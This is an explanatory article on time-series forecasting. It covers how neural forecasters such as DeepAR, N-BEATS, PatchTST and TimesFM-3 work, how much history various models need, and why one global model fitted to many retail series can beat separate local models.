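The rescaled window passes through a series of layers. A typical layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The non-linear function lets the effect of one month depend on the others, so that a jump in sales can count for less when similar jumps have faded before. Without it, any number of layers would reduce to one linear formula, an autoregression on the last 24 months.

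A loss function then scores the forecast, and training uses the score to adjust the weights. Suppose a network has a single weight $w$ and forecasts next month's sales as $w$ times this month's, in scaled units. With $w=0.9$ and sales of 1.08, the forecast is 0.972. If the outcome is 1.04, the squared error is 0.0046, and its derivative with respect to $w$ is −2 × 1.08 × 0.068 = −0.147. The negative sign means that a slightly larger $w$ would reduce the error. Gradient descent multiplies the derivative by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. A learning rate of 0.1 raises $w$ to 0.915, and the forecast for the same month improves to 0.988.

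Real training computes this derivative for every weight, averages it over a batch of windows and repeats the step many times. Training t0-alpha, which has 102 million parameters, took 150,000 steps and 28 hours on four Nvidia H100 processors. Each step covered up to 4.2 million time points.

Forecast errors change a neural network's weights only during training, whereas in exponential smoothing every new error changes the level. After training, the weights are fixed, and a new month's sales affect the forecast only as part of the input.

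### Distributions and quantiles

A network trained on squared error produces one number per future month, an estimate of the mean. Two common methods also give a range.

DeepAR outputs the parameters of a probability distribution, and its training maximises the probability that this distribution gives to the actual sales. The developer chooses the type of distribution, which for continuous data can be a normal distribution with a mean and a standard deviation. For counts, Salinas and colleagues use the negative binomial distribution, which has no negative values, a mean of $\mu$ and a variance of $\mu+\alpha\mu^2$, where $\alpha$ is a shape parameter, not a smoothing parameter. With $\mu=0.6$ and $\alpha=1$, it gives zero sales a probability of 62.5%, so it suits a slow-moving product far better than a normal distribution with the same mean.

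The alternative is to output the quantiles directly and train with quantile loss. The average loss at each level is lowest at the true quantile, so training moves each output towards it without assuming a shape for the distribution.

Estimating quantiles directly also has drawbacks. A network that estimates each one separately can put its 0.8 quantile above its 0.9 quantile. t0-alpha prevents this by computing the lowest quantile first and adding a positive amount to get each higher one. The network also learns only the quantile levels its developer chose. t0-alpha has five, from 0.1 to 0.9, so a shop that will accept running out in only one month in fifty cannot read off the 0.98 quantile it needs. A fitted distribution would supply that quantile, but the estimate's accuracy that far into the tail would depend heavily on the chosen distribution.

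### One step at a time or the whole horizon

DeepAR forecasts one step at a time. For monthly sales, it produces a distribution for next month, draws a random value from it, and uses that value as if it were real sales to forecast the month after. A full run gives one possible future, and repeating this process many times produces a distribution of futures.

This creates a mismatch, because the network receives actual sales during training and its own random draws when forecasting. The same mismatch causes serious trouble in language tasks, but Salinas and colleagues saw no harm to their forecasts. Covariates are a bigger obstacle, because step-by-step methods assume that the future values of all covariates are known, as Lim, Arık and colleagues (2019) point out in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*. For example, a network that uses the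 previous month's foot traffic cannot forecast the second month without a forecast of foot traffic for the first.

A direct method instead computes separate outputs for every month of the horizon at once. It never feeds forecasts back into the input, so it avoids both problems. But its quantiles describe each month separately and don't show how the months move together, which matters for a shop ordering a quarter's stock. For the umbrella forecasts from exponential smoothing, adding up the three monthly 0.9 quantiles would give a margin of 17.1 above the forecast total instead of the correct 13.8. DeepAR avoids this error because the retailer can add up the three months in each simulated future and take the quantile of the totals.

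Many networks use a method between these two, forecasting a block of steps at a time. One example is the first version of TimesFM, Google's pretrained forecaster, described by Sen and Zhou (2024) in *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting*. With blocks of 128 points, the model forecasts 256 points in two rounds, using the first block as part of the input for the second. With blocks of 32, it would need eight rounds, and errors would have more chances to accumulate. Sen and Zhou report that longer blocks worked better in practice for distant horizons.

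### Four designs from 2017 to 2022

DeepAR, from Amazon, is a recurrent network. At each step it combines the previous observation, the current covariates and a list of numbers carried over from the step before:

$$h_t=h(h_{t-1},\,y_{t-1},\,x_t)$$

The list $h_t$ summarises the past, as the level does in exponential smoothing, but it is updated by a learned non-linear function and its entries have no predefined meaning. DeepAR's main contribution was to train one such network on all of a retailer's series and use it to forecast full probability distributions.

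*N-BEATS* (Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues, 2019) dropped recurrence. The network takes in the whole input window at once and passes it through a stack of blocks made of ordinary layers. Each block produces a partial forecast of the full horizon and a "backcast", its reconstruction of the input it received. The network subtracts the backcast from that input, so the next block works on what remains, and the final forecast is the sum of the partial ones. One version separates trend from season by restricting some blocks to smooth curves and others to repeating waves. The published results use the median forecast of 180 networks that differ in input length, loss function and random starting weights. *N-BEATS* showed that a network with no components made for time series could compete with specialised methods. However, it produces only point forecasts.

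Lim and colleagues designed the Temporal Fusion Transformer to take three kinds of covariates as separate inputs: static ones, those known only for the past, and those known in advance. At each time step, a small network within the model gives every covariate a weight, and the weights sum to 1, so the model can reduce the influence of irrelevant inputs. It forecasts quantiles for the whole horizon directly.

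Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, rely on attention. Attention computes three lists of numbers from each item in a sequence: a query, a key and a value. A score for each pair of items comes from multiplying the query of one by the key of the other. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for each item is the weighted sum of the values:

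$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $d$ is the length of each key. Scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Exponential smoothing also takes a weighted average of past observations, but its weights depend only on each observation's age, while attention weights depend on the contents of the sequence.

Early transformers for forecasting treated each time point as an item, so the number of pairs of items grew with the square of the input length. *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (Nie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) introduced PatchTST, which groups neighbouring points into patches and treats each patch as an item. An input of 336 points becomes 42 overlapping patches of 16 points, which cuts the number of pairs by a factor of 64. On a set of 862 road-traffic series, patches reduced the training time from 10,040 seconds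 to 464 and the mean squared error from 0.397 to 0.367. PatchTST processes each series separately but uses the same weights for all of them.

### TimesFM-3 step by step

TimesFM-3, which Google Research released on 31 August 2026, is a transformer with 330 million parameters that can forecast several related series together (Jain and Sen, 2026). For example, the chain could give it 1,024 days of umbrella sales, raincoat sales for the same days and a promotion calendar that extends into the future.

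TimesFM-3 first rescales each series and cuts it into patches of 32 points, so 1,024 days become 32 patches. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, add that the rescaling also removes a straight-line trend from strongly trending series. The model accepts up to 15,360 points. It pads a shorter history with zeros and marks the padding so that the network ignores it. Monthly data fill very few patches, since 24 months take up only part of one and 60 months fit into two. Attention between patches can therefore contribute little to forecasts of such series, which depend mostly on the layers that process a single patch.

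A small network converts each patch into a list of 1,280 numbers. For the promotion calendar, it combines the current patch with future ones, because the chain already knows its planned promotions.

The lists then pass through 20 transformer layers, which alternate between two kinds of attention. Attention along time connects a patch only with earlier patches of the same series. Attention across series connects the patches of umbrellas, raincoats and promotions for the same dates. Together, they let a past promotion influence how the network represents umbrella sales on the dates of that promotion, and this representation can then influence the sales forecast for a later promotion.

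To forecast, TimesFM-3 appends placeholder patches for the future dates. These patches leave umbrella and raincoat sales blank but show the promotion calendar. The network fills in the entire horizon in one pass, whereas earlier versions of TimesFM worked block by block. Meyer and colleagues report that each output covers 64 points but the patches advance by 32, so the model blends neighbouring outputs where they overlap.

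A network trained only to forecast the next patch would be poor at filling in several blank patches, so training has to include blanks. This technique, called contiguous patch masking, comes from TiRex, another pretrained forecaster. *HART* (2026) describes a version that divides a training series into groups of adjacent patches and blanks out some of them at random. A diagram in *Timestral* (2026) shows why this works. The network normally forecasts patch 3 from patches 1 and 2. If patch 2 is blank, it has to forecast patch 3 from patch 1 alone, which trains it to forecast two patches ahead.

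TimesFM-3 outputs nine quantiles for each future date, from 0.1 to 0.9, so the widest interval a user can form from them is 80%. The model's point forecast is the median, so for a product that sells nothing on most days, an accurate point forecast is zero.

Jain and Sen illustrate covariates with ice cream sales. Without a promotion calendar, the forecast continues the weekly pattern. Adding the calendar raises the forecast by about 20% on each planned promotion day, because sales rose by a similar amount on past promotion days.

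The training data contain more than a trillion time points. Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, the model's documentation page, lists a public collection of series made for pretraining, Wikipedia page views up to November 2023, popular Google search terms up to the end of 2022, and synthetic data. A network can learn basic patterns from synthetic series, as Sen and Zhou explain for the first TimesFM. Synthetic series also supply covariates with known effects, which public data often lack. In the last phase of t0-alpha's training, only 8% of the series came from the collection of real data, 26% were mixtures of real series, and the rest were synthetic. Some of the synthetic series included decoy covariates that had no effect on the quantity being forecast, so that the network could learn to ignore them.

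Anyone can download TimesFM-3, but its licence allows only non-commercial use, so the retail chain could not use the downloaded weights to order stock. The first TimesFM had the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Google's *timesfm-1.0-200m* page. Jain and Sen announced that TimesFM-3 would become available through BigQuery, Google's cloud data service.

### What "zero-shot" means

*From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) defines a zero-shot forecast as one that uses the history of a new series without re-estimating any parameters. If the chain trained TimesFM-3 further on its own sales, the weights would change and the forecasts would no longer be zero-shot.

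Despite the term, the network needs the product's history as input, and a short or unusual history can still lead to a poor forecast. The patterns in that history may not be new to the network, because its training data contain many weekly and yearly cycles. The training data may even include the series that someone later uses as a test. Ebrahim and colleagues generated new series to rule out this overlap, but they note that TimesFM-3 may have trained on synthetic series of the same general kind.

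Simple exponential smoothing can also adapt to a series without fitting anything. A retailer could set $\alpha=0.5$ for every product without estimating it. The rule for turning sales into a level would then be the same for umbrellas and toys, but their levels would differ because the rule uses each product's own sales.

A pretrained network is a far more elaborate fixed rule. It first uses the series's typical size and spread to rescale it. Attention then uses fixed parameters to compute new weights for each input, as Chen and Wang emphasise. For instance, if the latest patch resembles one from just before an earlier peak, attention could give the earlier patch a large weight and the forecast could include a similar peak. It is hard to establish whether TimesFM-3 does this for a particular series. Ebrahim and colleagues say their experiments can measure what the model does but cannot explain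 why.

The network also stores nothing between forecasts. When the next month's figures arrive, the chain has to submit the history again, whereas simple exponential smoothing needs only the last level and the new sales figure.

### The other "state-space models"

In deep learning, "state-space model" usually refers to a type of network layer, which causes confusion because the term has other meanings elsewhere. Gu and Dao (2023) acknowledge in *Mamba* that different fields use it for many different things, including Kalman filters. The best-known deep learning examples are S4, which Gu, Goel and Ré (2021) introduced in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, and its successor Mamba. Both are general-purpose designs for long sequences such as text and audio.

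An S4 layer turns a sequence of inputs $u_k$ into outputs $y_k$ through a list of state values $x_k$:

$$x_k=\bar{A}x_{k-1}+\bar{B}u_k,\qquad y_k=Cx_k$$

Simple exponential smoothing has exactly this form. With a single state value, $\bar{A}=0.5$, $\bar{B}=0.5$ and $C=1$, the state is the level for $\alpha=0.5$.

The two differ in what the states mean and where the numbers in the matrices come from. In a statistical state-space model, a person decides that one state is the level and another the growth per month. Gu and colleagues use the equations as a "black-box representation" and learn the matrices by gradient descent, along with the rest of the network. The states have no fixed meanings, because the layer produces the same outputs if its states are replaced by suitable combinations of one another and the matrices change to match. The starting values of $\bar{A}$ still matter because they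 affect how well the states retain the history. In earlier work that Gu and colleagues cite, replacing a random matrix with one designed to retain the history raised accuracy from 60% to 98% in recognising handwritten digits from a sequence of pixels.

The layer's equations also contain no random terms. *On the Relation of State Space Models and Hidden Markov Models* (Ghojogh, Sepanj and Ghojogh, 2026) calls S4 and Mamba deterministic for this reason and contrasts them with classical probabilistic models. Without a noise variance and a state variance, there is no Kalman gain and no formula for a prediction interval. A forecaster built from such layers has to learn its intervals like any other network, by training with a quantile loss or predicting a distribution's parameters.

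Mamba makes some of the matrices depend on the current input, so the layer can store one value and ignore the next. This loosely resembles a Kalman gain that changes over time, but the gain in the local level model does not depend on the sales figures. Sales of 108 or 300 umbrellas would move the level by the same fraction of the error, whereas in Mamba the size of the input can change how much of it the layer retains.

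Some designs combine statistical state-space models with neural networks. *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) builds Kalman filtering into a neural layer for language models, and some forecasting models use a neural network to set the parameters of a statistical state-space model.

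## How much history each kind of model needs

The history a model needs depends on how many quantities it has to estimate and how noisy the data are. A local model must estimate all of these quantities from one series. A pretrained forecaster can work from much less history because its weights are already fixed.

### The bare minimum

A model needs more observations than parameters, which the textbook chapter *Forecasting very short time series* calls the only theoretical limit. Hyndman and Kostenko (2007), in *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models*, discuss this limit for three common types of seasonal model. For monthly data, counting gives:

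| Model | Quantities to count | Minimum months |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with a trend and monthly effects | Intercept, slope, 11 monthly effects | 14 |
| Additive Holt-Winters | 3 smoothing parameters, starting level and growth, 11 monthly effects | 17 |
| ARIMA(0,1,1)(0,1,1)$_{12}$ | 2 coefficients, 13 months lost to differencing | 16 |

Only 11 of the 12 monthly effects are free because they must sum to zero. The ARIMA model has two coefficients, but it uses the difference between each monthly change and the change a year earlier, which can first be calculated in month 14. In general, Holt-Winters needs $m+5$ observations and a seasonal ARIMA model needs $p+q+P+Q+d+mD+1$. *Time Series Analysis for Physiological and Endocrinological Data* (2026) also counts the noise variance as a parameter, which would add one to each minimum.

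The retail chain's eight-month-old products fall short of all three minimums. Below the minimum, the margins of error are infinite, according to Foresight (2007), the journal that published Hyndman and Kostenko's article.

Weekly data with a yearly cycle need far more observations. *Optimal Combination Forecasts on Retail Multi-Dimensional Sales Data* (2019) had 110 weeks of sales and held back 4 for testing. It also kept a full year for fitting, so the model's lags could reach back only 54 weeks, enough for one yearly difference or one yearly autoregressive term, but not both.

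### Noise raises the requirement

Seventeen months of sales may include only one December. Suppose the true December effect is 30 extra umbrellas and the noise has a standard deviation of 4. Even if the shop knows the level exactly, an 80% interval for the effect is the estimate plus or minus 5.1 umbrellas. With a standard deviation of 20, the margin is 25.6, almost as large as the effect. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of Decembers, so the noisier product would need 25 Decembers to match the precision the other gets from one.

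Hyndman and Kostenko conclude that no simple rules exist for sample size. *Forecasting very short time series* finds no justification for the common advice to use at least 30 observations for ARIMA. Kendzerska, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Trends in outpatient and inpatient visits for separate ambulatory-care-sensitive conditions*, say that a minimum of 50 is also unjustified. For their monthly data on medical visits in Ontario, they followed a recommendation to use four to five years of history when forecasting one or two years ahead.

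### The cost of estimating and choosing

Suppose sales scatter around a fixed mean with variance $\sigma^2$, and the forecast is the average of $n$ past months. That average has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. The next month's noise is independent of it, so the variance of the forecast error is $\sigma^2(1+1/n)$. In a regression, each further coefficient adds roughly the same amount, provided that future inputs resemble past ones. With $p$ coefficients, the one-step error variance is therefore

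$$\text{Var}(y_{n+1}-\hat y_{n+1})\approx\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{p}{n}\right)$$

Estimating three coefficients raises the variance of the forecast error by 12.5% with 24 observations and by 1.5% with 200. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4, the typical error grows to 4.24 with 24 observations and 4.03 with 200.

Seasonal patterns take a lot of history to estimate. Forecasting each calendar month by its own average takes 12 coefficients, and two years of data give only two observations for each, so estimation error raises the forecast's error variance by 50%. Using one overall average raises it by only 4%, plus the variance of the monthly effects it ignores. The seasonal forecast is better on average only if those effects have a standard deviation above about 0.68 times that of the noise, so ignoring a real but weak seasonal pattern can improve the forecast.

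Hyndsight's *Fitting models to short time series* suggests Fourier terms, which describe the season with a few sine and cosine waves, as an alternative with fewer coefficients. Three pairs of waves need 6 coefficients, whereas separate effects for 52 weeks need 51. The waves can miss a sharp peak, such as one in the week before Christmas.

Choosing the model's form from the same data adds further error, which the formula leaves out. Under AIC, an extra parameter is kept if it raises twice the log-likelihood by more than 2. In a long series, a parameter with no real effect passes this test about 16% of the time. If the software separately tests ten such parameters that are unrelated to each other, the chance that at least one passes is 82%. The selected parameter is also likely to be one whose estimated effect is large by chance, so it adds more error than a useless parameter chosen in advance.

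AICc reduces the risk of overfitting short series by penalizing extra parameters more heavily than AIC does, so it usually selects a very simple model. *Forecasting very short time series* describes an automatic ARIMA search on the 144 series with fewer than 20 observations in an early forecasting competition. The search chose models with at most one coefficient for 127 of them.

### A network trained on one short series

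A single 60-month series gives only 34 training windows of 27 months, each with 24 months of input and 3 months to forecast. The months to forecast all fall within the last 36, because the first 24 serve only as input. Even a very small network, with 24 inputs, one layer of 32 units and 3 outputs, has 899 weights.

With about 25 weights for each distinct outcome, the network can reproduce the past almost perfectly, including the noise. If umbrella sales jumped one March after a weak January, some combination of weights will fit that coincidence as if it were a recurring pattern. Developers can limit this by penalising large weights or stopping training early. Such penalties allow a model to have more parameters than observations, as Hyndsight notes for regression. But choosing how strong the penalty should be, or when to stop, requires held-back data, and a 60-month series leaves few observations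 for that.

### Learning curves in 2019 and 2026

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019), in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, tested whether short histories explained the poor results of machine learning in an influential 2018 comparison. That comparison used 1,045 monthly series of 66 to 144 observations each. Cerqueira and colleagues took 90 longer series, cut each to 1,000 observations, and fitted every method to 18 of them, then to 19, and so on to the end. At each length they ranked the methods by MASE and averaged the ranks over the 90 series.

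The five statistical methods included ETS and automatic ARIMA. The five machine-learning methods, which included random forests and a rule-based regression, all forecast from the last 10 values. For forecasts one step ahead, the statistical methods did better with up to 144 observations, and machine learning overtook them as the histories grew, though the article gives no exact crossover point. For forecasts 18 steps ahead, machine learning only caught up with the statistical methods, and ARIMA had the best average rank of all ten methods. The machine-learning methods may have been at a disadvantage here because they reached step 18 by using their own earlier forecasts as inputs.

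This experiment supports the view that flexible local models, which are fitted to one series at a time, need longer series. It did not test neural networks, so it cannot establish how long a series they need. It also tested only local models, whereas global training has since let a single network learn from thousands of short series, and users can apply pretrained forecasters without fitting them.

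*When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (Jerome and Simon, 2026) examines how much data a classical method needs to beat a pretrained forecaster. It compares three pretrained forecasters (Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and Lag-Llama) with ETS, ARIMA, the naive forecast and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, on 30 datasets. The classical methods were given between 2% and 100% of the training data. On 16 datasets, the pretrained forecasters won at every training size. On 6, a classical method overtook them with at most 5% of the data. On the other 8, the break-even point ranged from 24 to 22,177 samples.

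This range is too wide to use as a rule of thumb. Jerome and Simon also found that simple features of a dataset did not predict which group it would fall into, so a company usually has to run a trial. TimesFM-3 appeared after their study, and a stronger pretrained forecaster would probably raise some of the break-even points.

### What developers train on

Pretraining moves most of the data requirement from the user to the developer. With 60 months of sales for all 5,000 products, the chain would have 300,000 observations. TimesFM-3's training data contain over three million times as many.

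Ross (2026), in *On foundation models for time series*, describes a widely used public collection of almost a terabyte of time series, ranging from bitcoin prices to climate simulations and server logs. Training on such a mixture assumes that patterns learned in one domain help in another, which is only partly true. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) tested pretrained forecasters on private electricity data and found that their zero-shot performance depended strongly on the domains in their training data.

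Some developers use a much narrower collection of real data. *Toto 2.0* (2026), a family of pretrained forecasters from the monitoring company Datadog, takes all its real training series from measurements of Datadog's own computer systems, such as processor load and error rates. These make up 42.5% of the training mix, and the rest is synthetic. The synthetic series, which developers can generate in any quantity, add shifting trends, abrupt changes and long-range dependence.

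The program that generates synthetic series has built-in assumptions about how series behave, as do the equations of a state-space model. A statistician writes down one structure for one series, while the generator draws thousands of structures at random and the network learns to forecast from examples of them all. If a pattern is missing from both the synthetic and the real training data, the network has no examples from which to learn it.

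### Gains from larger models and more data

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, measured how accuracy depends on a pretrained forecaster's size and the length of its input. They ran 21 models on 23 forecasting tasks and fitted this equation:

$$\log R=0.966+0.0429\log H-0.362\log L-0.00185\log N\log L+0.0222(\log L)^2$$

$R$ is the model's MASE divided by that of the seasonal naive forecast, $H$ is the horizon, $L$ is the number of past observations in the input, and $N$ is the number of parameters in millions. According to the equation, a model with ten times as many parameters has an error about 2.9% lower when the input is 1,024 points long and 3.8% lower when it is 8,192 points long. For a model of TimesFM-3's size, extending the input from 1,024 to 4,096 points lowers the error by about 4.6%, and extending it beyond about 4,400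 points brings no further improvement.

These gains are small, and the equation's predictions miss the measured averages by about 10%, so it describes a tendency across models and cannot rank two particular ones. It also provides little information about monthly sales, because the tasks all had more than 1,000 past observations, which would take over 83 years to collect at one a month.

Dai and colleagues explain the link between model size and length of history with a simple regression model. The error variance has three parts: noise, uncertainty about each coefficient the model uses, and the effect of coefficients it leaves out. More history shrinks only the second part. A model that uses more coefficients therefore gains more from a long history, whereas a small model's error soon levels off.

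Evidence on the amount of training data is narrower. *TradeFM* (2026) trained models of 125 to 500 million parameters on records of financial trades, and the loss was proportional to the data size raised to the power −0.19. At that rate, doubling the data cuts the loss by about 12%. *TailDART* (2026), another financial forecaster, did best with 2.6 million parameters and clearly worse with 10 million. But every size used the same learning rate, and according to the paper, better tuning could change which size performs best.

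### When fine-tuning pays

A company can also fine-tune a pretrained forecaster by training it further on the company's own series. Jerome and Simon used LoRA, a common method that needs little compute because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. It rarely improved the forecasts, and on short series it made them up to 52% worse, probably because of the same overfitting that affects a network trained from scratch. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* also found no consistent advantage for fine-tuned models on unseen data.

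Fine-tuning is more promising when a company has many long series of a kind missing from the training collection. The company still needs to test whether it works in its own case. Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, recommends rolling-origin tests on the organisation's own data, against well-implemented statistical models.

### Products with little or no history

Eight months of sales don't cover a full year, so the rest of a product's seasonal pattern has to come from other data. In *Forecasting Short Seasonal Time Series Using Aggregate and Analogous Series*, Leonard (2007) recommends using sales of similar products and total sales for the product's group. If umbrellas as a group sell 30% above their usual level in December, a new umbrella with a level of 40 sales a month gets a December forecast of 52.

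A Bayesian model can borrow a seasonal pattern from a longer series along with the uncertainty in that pattern. Minimize Regret's *Modeling Short Time Series with Prior Knowledge* (2019) describes a case study that estimated a seasonal pattern from a long related series and used the posterior distribution as the prior for a short one. New data from the short series can then correct the borrowed pattern.

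Before a product's first sale, even the level of its sales is unknown. A zero-shot forecaster that takes only the product's own past has no input, so the forecast must rely on covariates such as price and category, or on earlier launches. Suppose nine comparable umbrellas each sold between 20 and 90 units in their first month, with 20 the lowest figure and 90 the highest. If the new umbrella is effectively another draw from the same group, its first-month sales have an 80% chance of falling in that range, because it has a 10% chance of selling the least of the ten and a 10% chance of selling the most. Such a wide range is of limited use for ordering stock, but a few weeks of sales will narrow it.

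### Long series with several cycles

High-frequency data have the opposite problem. In an example from *Long, multiple and non-periodic seasonal cycles*, a call centre counts calls every 15 minutes, so a daily cycle has 96 periods, a weekly cycle 672 and a yearly cycle 35,040. A Holt-Winters model with a yearly season would need a separate state for each period in the year, and standard automatic ETS and ARIMA allow only one seasonal cycle.

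Computing limits can also restrict the history and seasonal patterns a model uses. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) treated weekly series as non-seasonal because a seasonal ARIMA search with a period of 52 ran out of memory. Its hourly weather series had up to 17,000 points, but every method received only the last 2,016, because the ARIMA search never finished on series that long and the pretrained forecasters in the test accepted at most 2,048 points. Those twelve weeks contain 84 daily cycles but no complete yearly cycle. TimesFM-3's limit of 15,360 points would cover 640 days of hourly data.

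With thousands of observations, a small model has almost no estimation error, and the remaining error comes from its simplified form. *Forecasting very long time series* suggests that simple models often approximate the real process well up to about 200 observations, after which their differences from it become more obvious. More data cannot correct those differences in a simple model, but they can make it possible to fit a more flexible one.

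### When old data mislead

A long history helps only if the future resembles it. Kendzerska and colleagues fitted ARIMA models to monthly data from 2016 to 2019 and used them to project phone and video visits for a chronic lung disease in March to May 2020. They projected 3.13 visits a month per 100,000 adults, with a 95% interval of 2.66 to 3.60, but the actual rate was 133.27. Ten more years of earlier data would not have helped, because the pandemic had begun and Ontario had introduced billing codes for remote visits in mid-March.

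After such a break, a model has to give less weight to earlier data. If the rate jumps from 3 to 133 and stays there, simple exponential smoothing with $\alpha=0.5$ reaches a level of 117 after three months, but with $\alpha=0.1$ it reaches only 38. If the series was stable before the break, the estimate of $\alpha$ tends to be low, so the model adapts too slowly.

The forecaster can also discard the data from before the break. Suppose umbrella sales had a constant level for 48 months, then rose to a new one six months ago. An average of all 54 months falls short of the new level by eight-ninths of the rise. An average of the last six months has more estimation error, but it forecasts better on average if the rise exceeds 0.43 standard deviations of the noise. Discarding the old data does more harm when sales are seasonal, because six months are too few to estimate a yearly pattern. A step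 covariate, like the one for the seat-belt law, avoids this problem by letting the level jump while the model keeps its old seasonal effects.

This works when the forecaster knows the date of the break. Chen and Wang describe models whose coefficients drift gradually and change-point models, which estimate the break dates and separate coefficients for each segment. Change-point models need enough data in each segment, so they are least reliable just after a break.

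A pretrained forecaster can respond to a structural break because its attention weights depend on the recent input. But, as Chen and Wang point out, this does not by itself specify how the underlying process changes. *Toto 2.0*'s synthetic data includes abrupt changes, which at least give the network examples to learn from. It is hard to judge from published results how well such training works because, according to Hyndman, benchmarks rarely report how models handle structural breaks.

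## Fitting one model to many series

A global model can learn from the sales of all 5,000 products, but it must forecast each with the same function. *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (Montero-Manso and Hyndman, 2021) argues that this can work for any set of series, although forecasters long assumed that the series had to resemble one another. The paper shows that a single function can reproduce the forecasts of any collection of local models, and that choosing one function for all series carries less risk of overfitting than choosing a separate one for each.

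### One function for different series

Suppose umbrella sales grow by 2 a month and raincoat sales by 5, without noise, and both products sold 100 units this month. The local rules are "add 2" and "add 5". A global rule that uses only this month's sales cannot replace them, because it would have to turn 100 into both 102 and 105. But umbrella sales were 98 last month and raincoat sales were 95, so a rule with two lags works for both:

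$$\hat y_{t+1}=2y_t-y_{t-1}$$

The function gives 200 − 98 = 102 for umbrellas and 200 − 95 = 105 for raincoats. It computes the growth rate from each product's history, so the growth rate is no longer a parameter of the model.

Montero-Manso and Hyndman prove a general version of this. For any finite set of series and any local method, there is a single function that turns each series's complete history into the forecast the local method would make for it. The function would fail to exist only if two series had identical histories but different forecasts, and a local method can't produce that because the history is its only input. The proof makes no assumption about how similar the series are. In a sense, retailers already use such a function when they apply the rule "fit an ETS model to this history and forecast three months" to every product.

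The result requires the global function to use the complete history. Two products may have the same sales over the last 12 months but different sales before that. Local models with 12 lags are estimated from each product's own history, so they can have different coefficients and give different forecasts, but a global model with 12 lags has to give the same forecast for both. A global autoregression therefore generally needs more lags than the local ones it replaces.

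The result also fails for regression problems in general, because two cases can have identical inputs and different outcomes. For example, ice cream and umbrella sales both depend on the temperature. Separate regressions can forecast high ice cream sales and low umbrella sales for a hot day, but a pooled regression on temperature alone gives the same forecast for both. Adding each product's past sales as an input solves the problem because the two products have different histories.

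### Why many small models overfit more than one large one

A function that could reproduce good forecasts is of little use if fitting it produces a bad one. To compare the risks, Montero-Manso and Hyndman use a standard bound from machine learning. Let $E_{in}$ be a method's average error on past data, $E_{out}$ its expected error on new data, and $|\mathcal H|$ the number of functions the method can choose from. If errors lie between 0 and 1 and the series is worth $N$ independent observations, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

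$$E_{out}<E_{in}+\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal H|+\log(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

A function chosen in advance is unlikely to have a past error far below its expected future error. But the best of a million functions may have a low past error only by luck, so the bound becomes looser as the number of candidates grows.

Now take $K$ independent series. If a local method chooses among three functions for each series, it has 9 possible combinations for two series and $3^K$ for all of them. A global method makes one choice from its own set, $\mathcal J$. For both methods, the bound on the average error over all series has the form

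$$E_{out}<E_{in}+\sqrt{\frac{C+\log(2/\delta)}{2NK}}$$

where $C$ measures the method's complexity. For the global method, $C$ is $\log|\mathcal J|$. For the local method, it is the sum of $\log|\mathcal H_i|$ over all $K$ series, where $\mathcal H_i$ is the set of functions available for series $i$. Each extra series adds observations to the denominator for both methods, but it increases $C$ only for the local one. The last term of the global bound therefore shrinks with the square root of $K$, while the local one stays almost constant.

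For example, 1,000 local models with 2 coefficients each together have 2,000 parameters, while one global autoregression with 50 lags and a constant has 51. A computer typically stores each parameter as one of about $2^{64}$ possible numbers, so the logarithm of the number of functions is proportional to the number of parameters. With $N=60$ and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is 0.86 for the local models and 0.14 for the global one. The global model would keep this advantage until it had about 2,000 parameters.

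The bound is very loose, since a margin of 0.86 guarantees almost nothing when the worst possible error is 1. Montero-Manso and Hyndman use it only to compare the two approaches, and they acknowledge that a better bound does not guarantee a lower error. A global model that is too simple will have similar errors on past and new data, but both will be large. They therefore advise making a global model much more complex than any single local one, by giving it more lags, adding non-linear terms, or splitting the series into groups with a model for each.

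### Pooled linear autoregression on real data

They tested this advice with deliberately simple models. The simplest, a pooled linear autoregression, needs no neural network. They divided each series by its average naive error, cut all the series into windows, stacked the windows in one table and fitted a single set of coefficients by least squares. The model had no information about the seasonal period. They compared it mainly with automatic ARIMA, ETS and the theta method, which is equivalent to simple exponential smoothing with a constant drift.

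One test used M1 Monthly, a mix of 617 economic, business and demographic series from an early forecasting competition. With about 25 lags, the pooled model beat all the local methods. Automatic ARIMA used a total of about 1,600 parameters across the same series.

The error fell by almost 30% when the number of lags rose from 12 to 13. Montero-Manso and Hyndman attribute such jumps to the mix of seasonal and non-seasonal series, which one set of coefficients can fit only if the lags cover more than a full season. With 13 lags, for instance, the model can add the change that occurred at the same time last year to the latest value. This captures a December peak and adds only some noise to the forecasts of non-seasonal series.

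A local model could not have learned this pattern so easily. Fitting a local autoregression with 40 lags requires at least 80 observations, and reliable estimates require 10 to 100 times as many observations as coefficients.

The pooled linear model also beat the local methods on nearly all the other collections, which included hospital patient counts, Wikipedia page views and hourly electricity use. Some of these tests excluded series that were too short for the number of lags. On the full M3 Monthly collection of 1,428 series, where the shortest series limited the number of lags, the pooled linear model was much less accurate than the local methods, but a pooled five-layer neural network was about as accurate as they were.

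Extra lags made the pooled model worse on two collections with many zeros, car-part sales and weekly profits on individual retail products. With only a few lags, it still beat the local methods by a wide margin. Montero-Manso and Hyndman say they have no good explanation.

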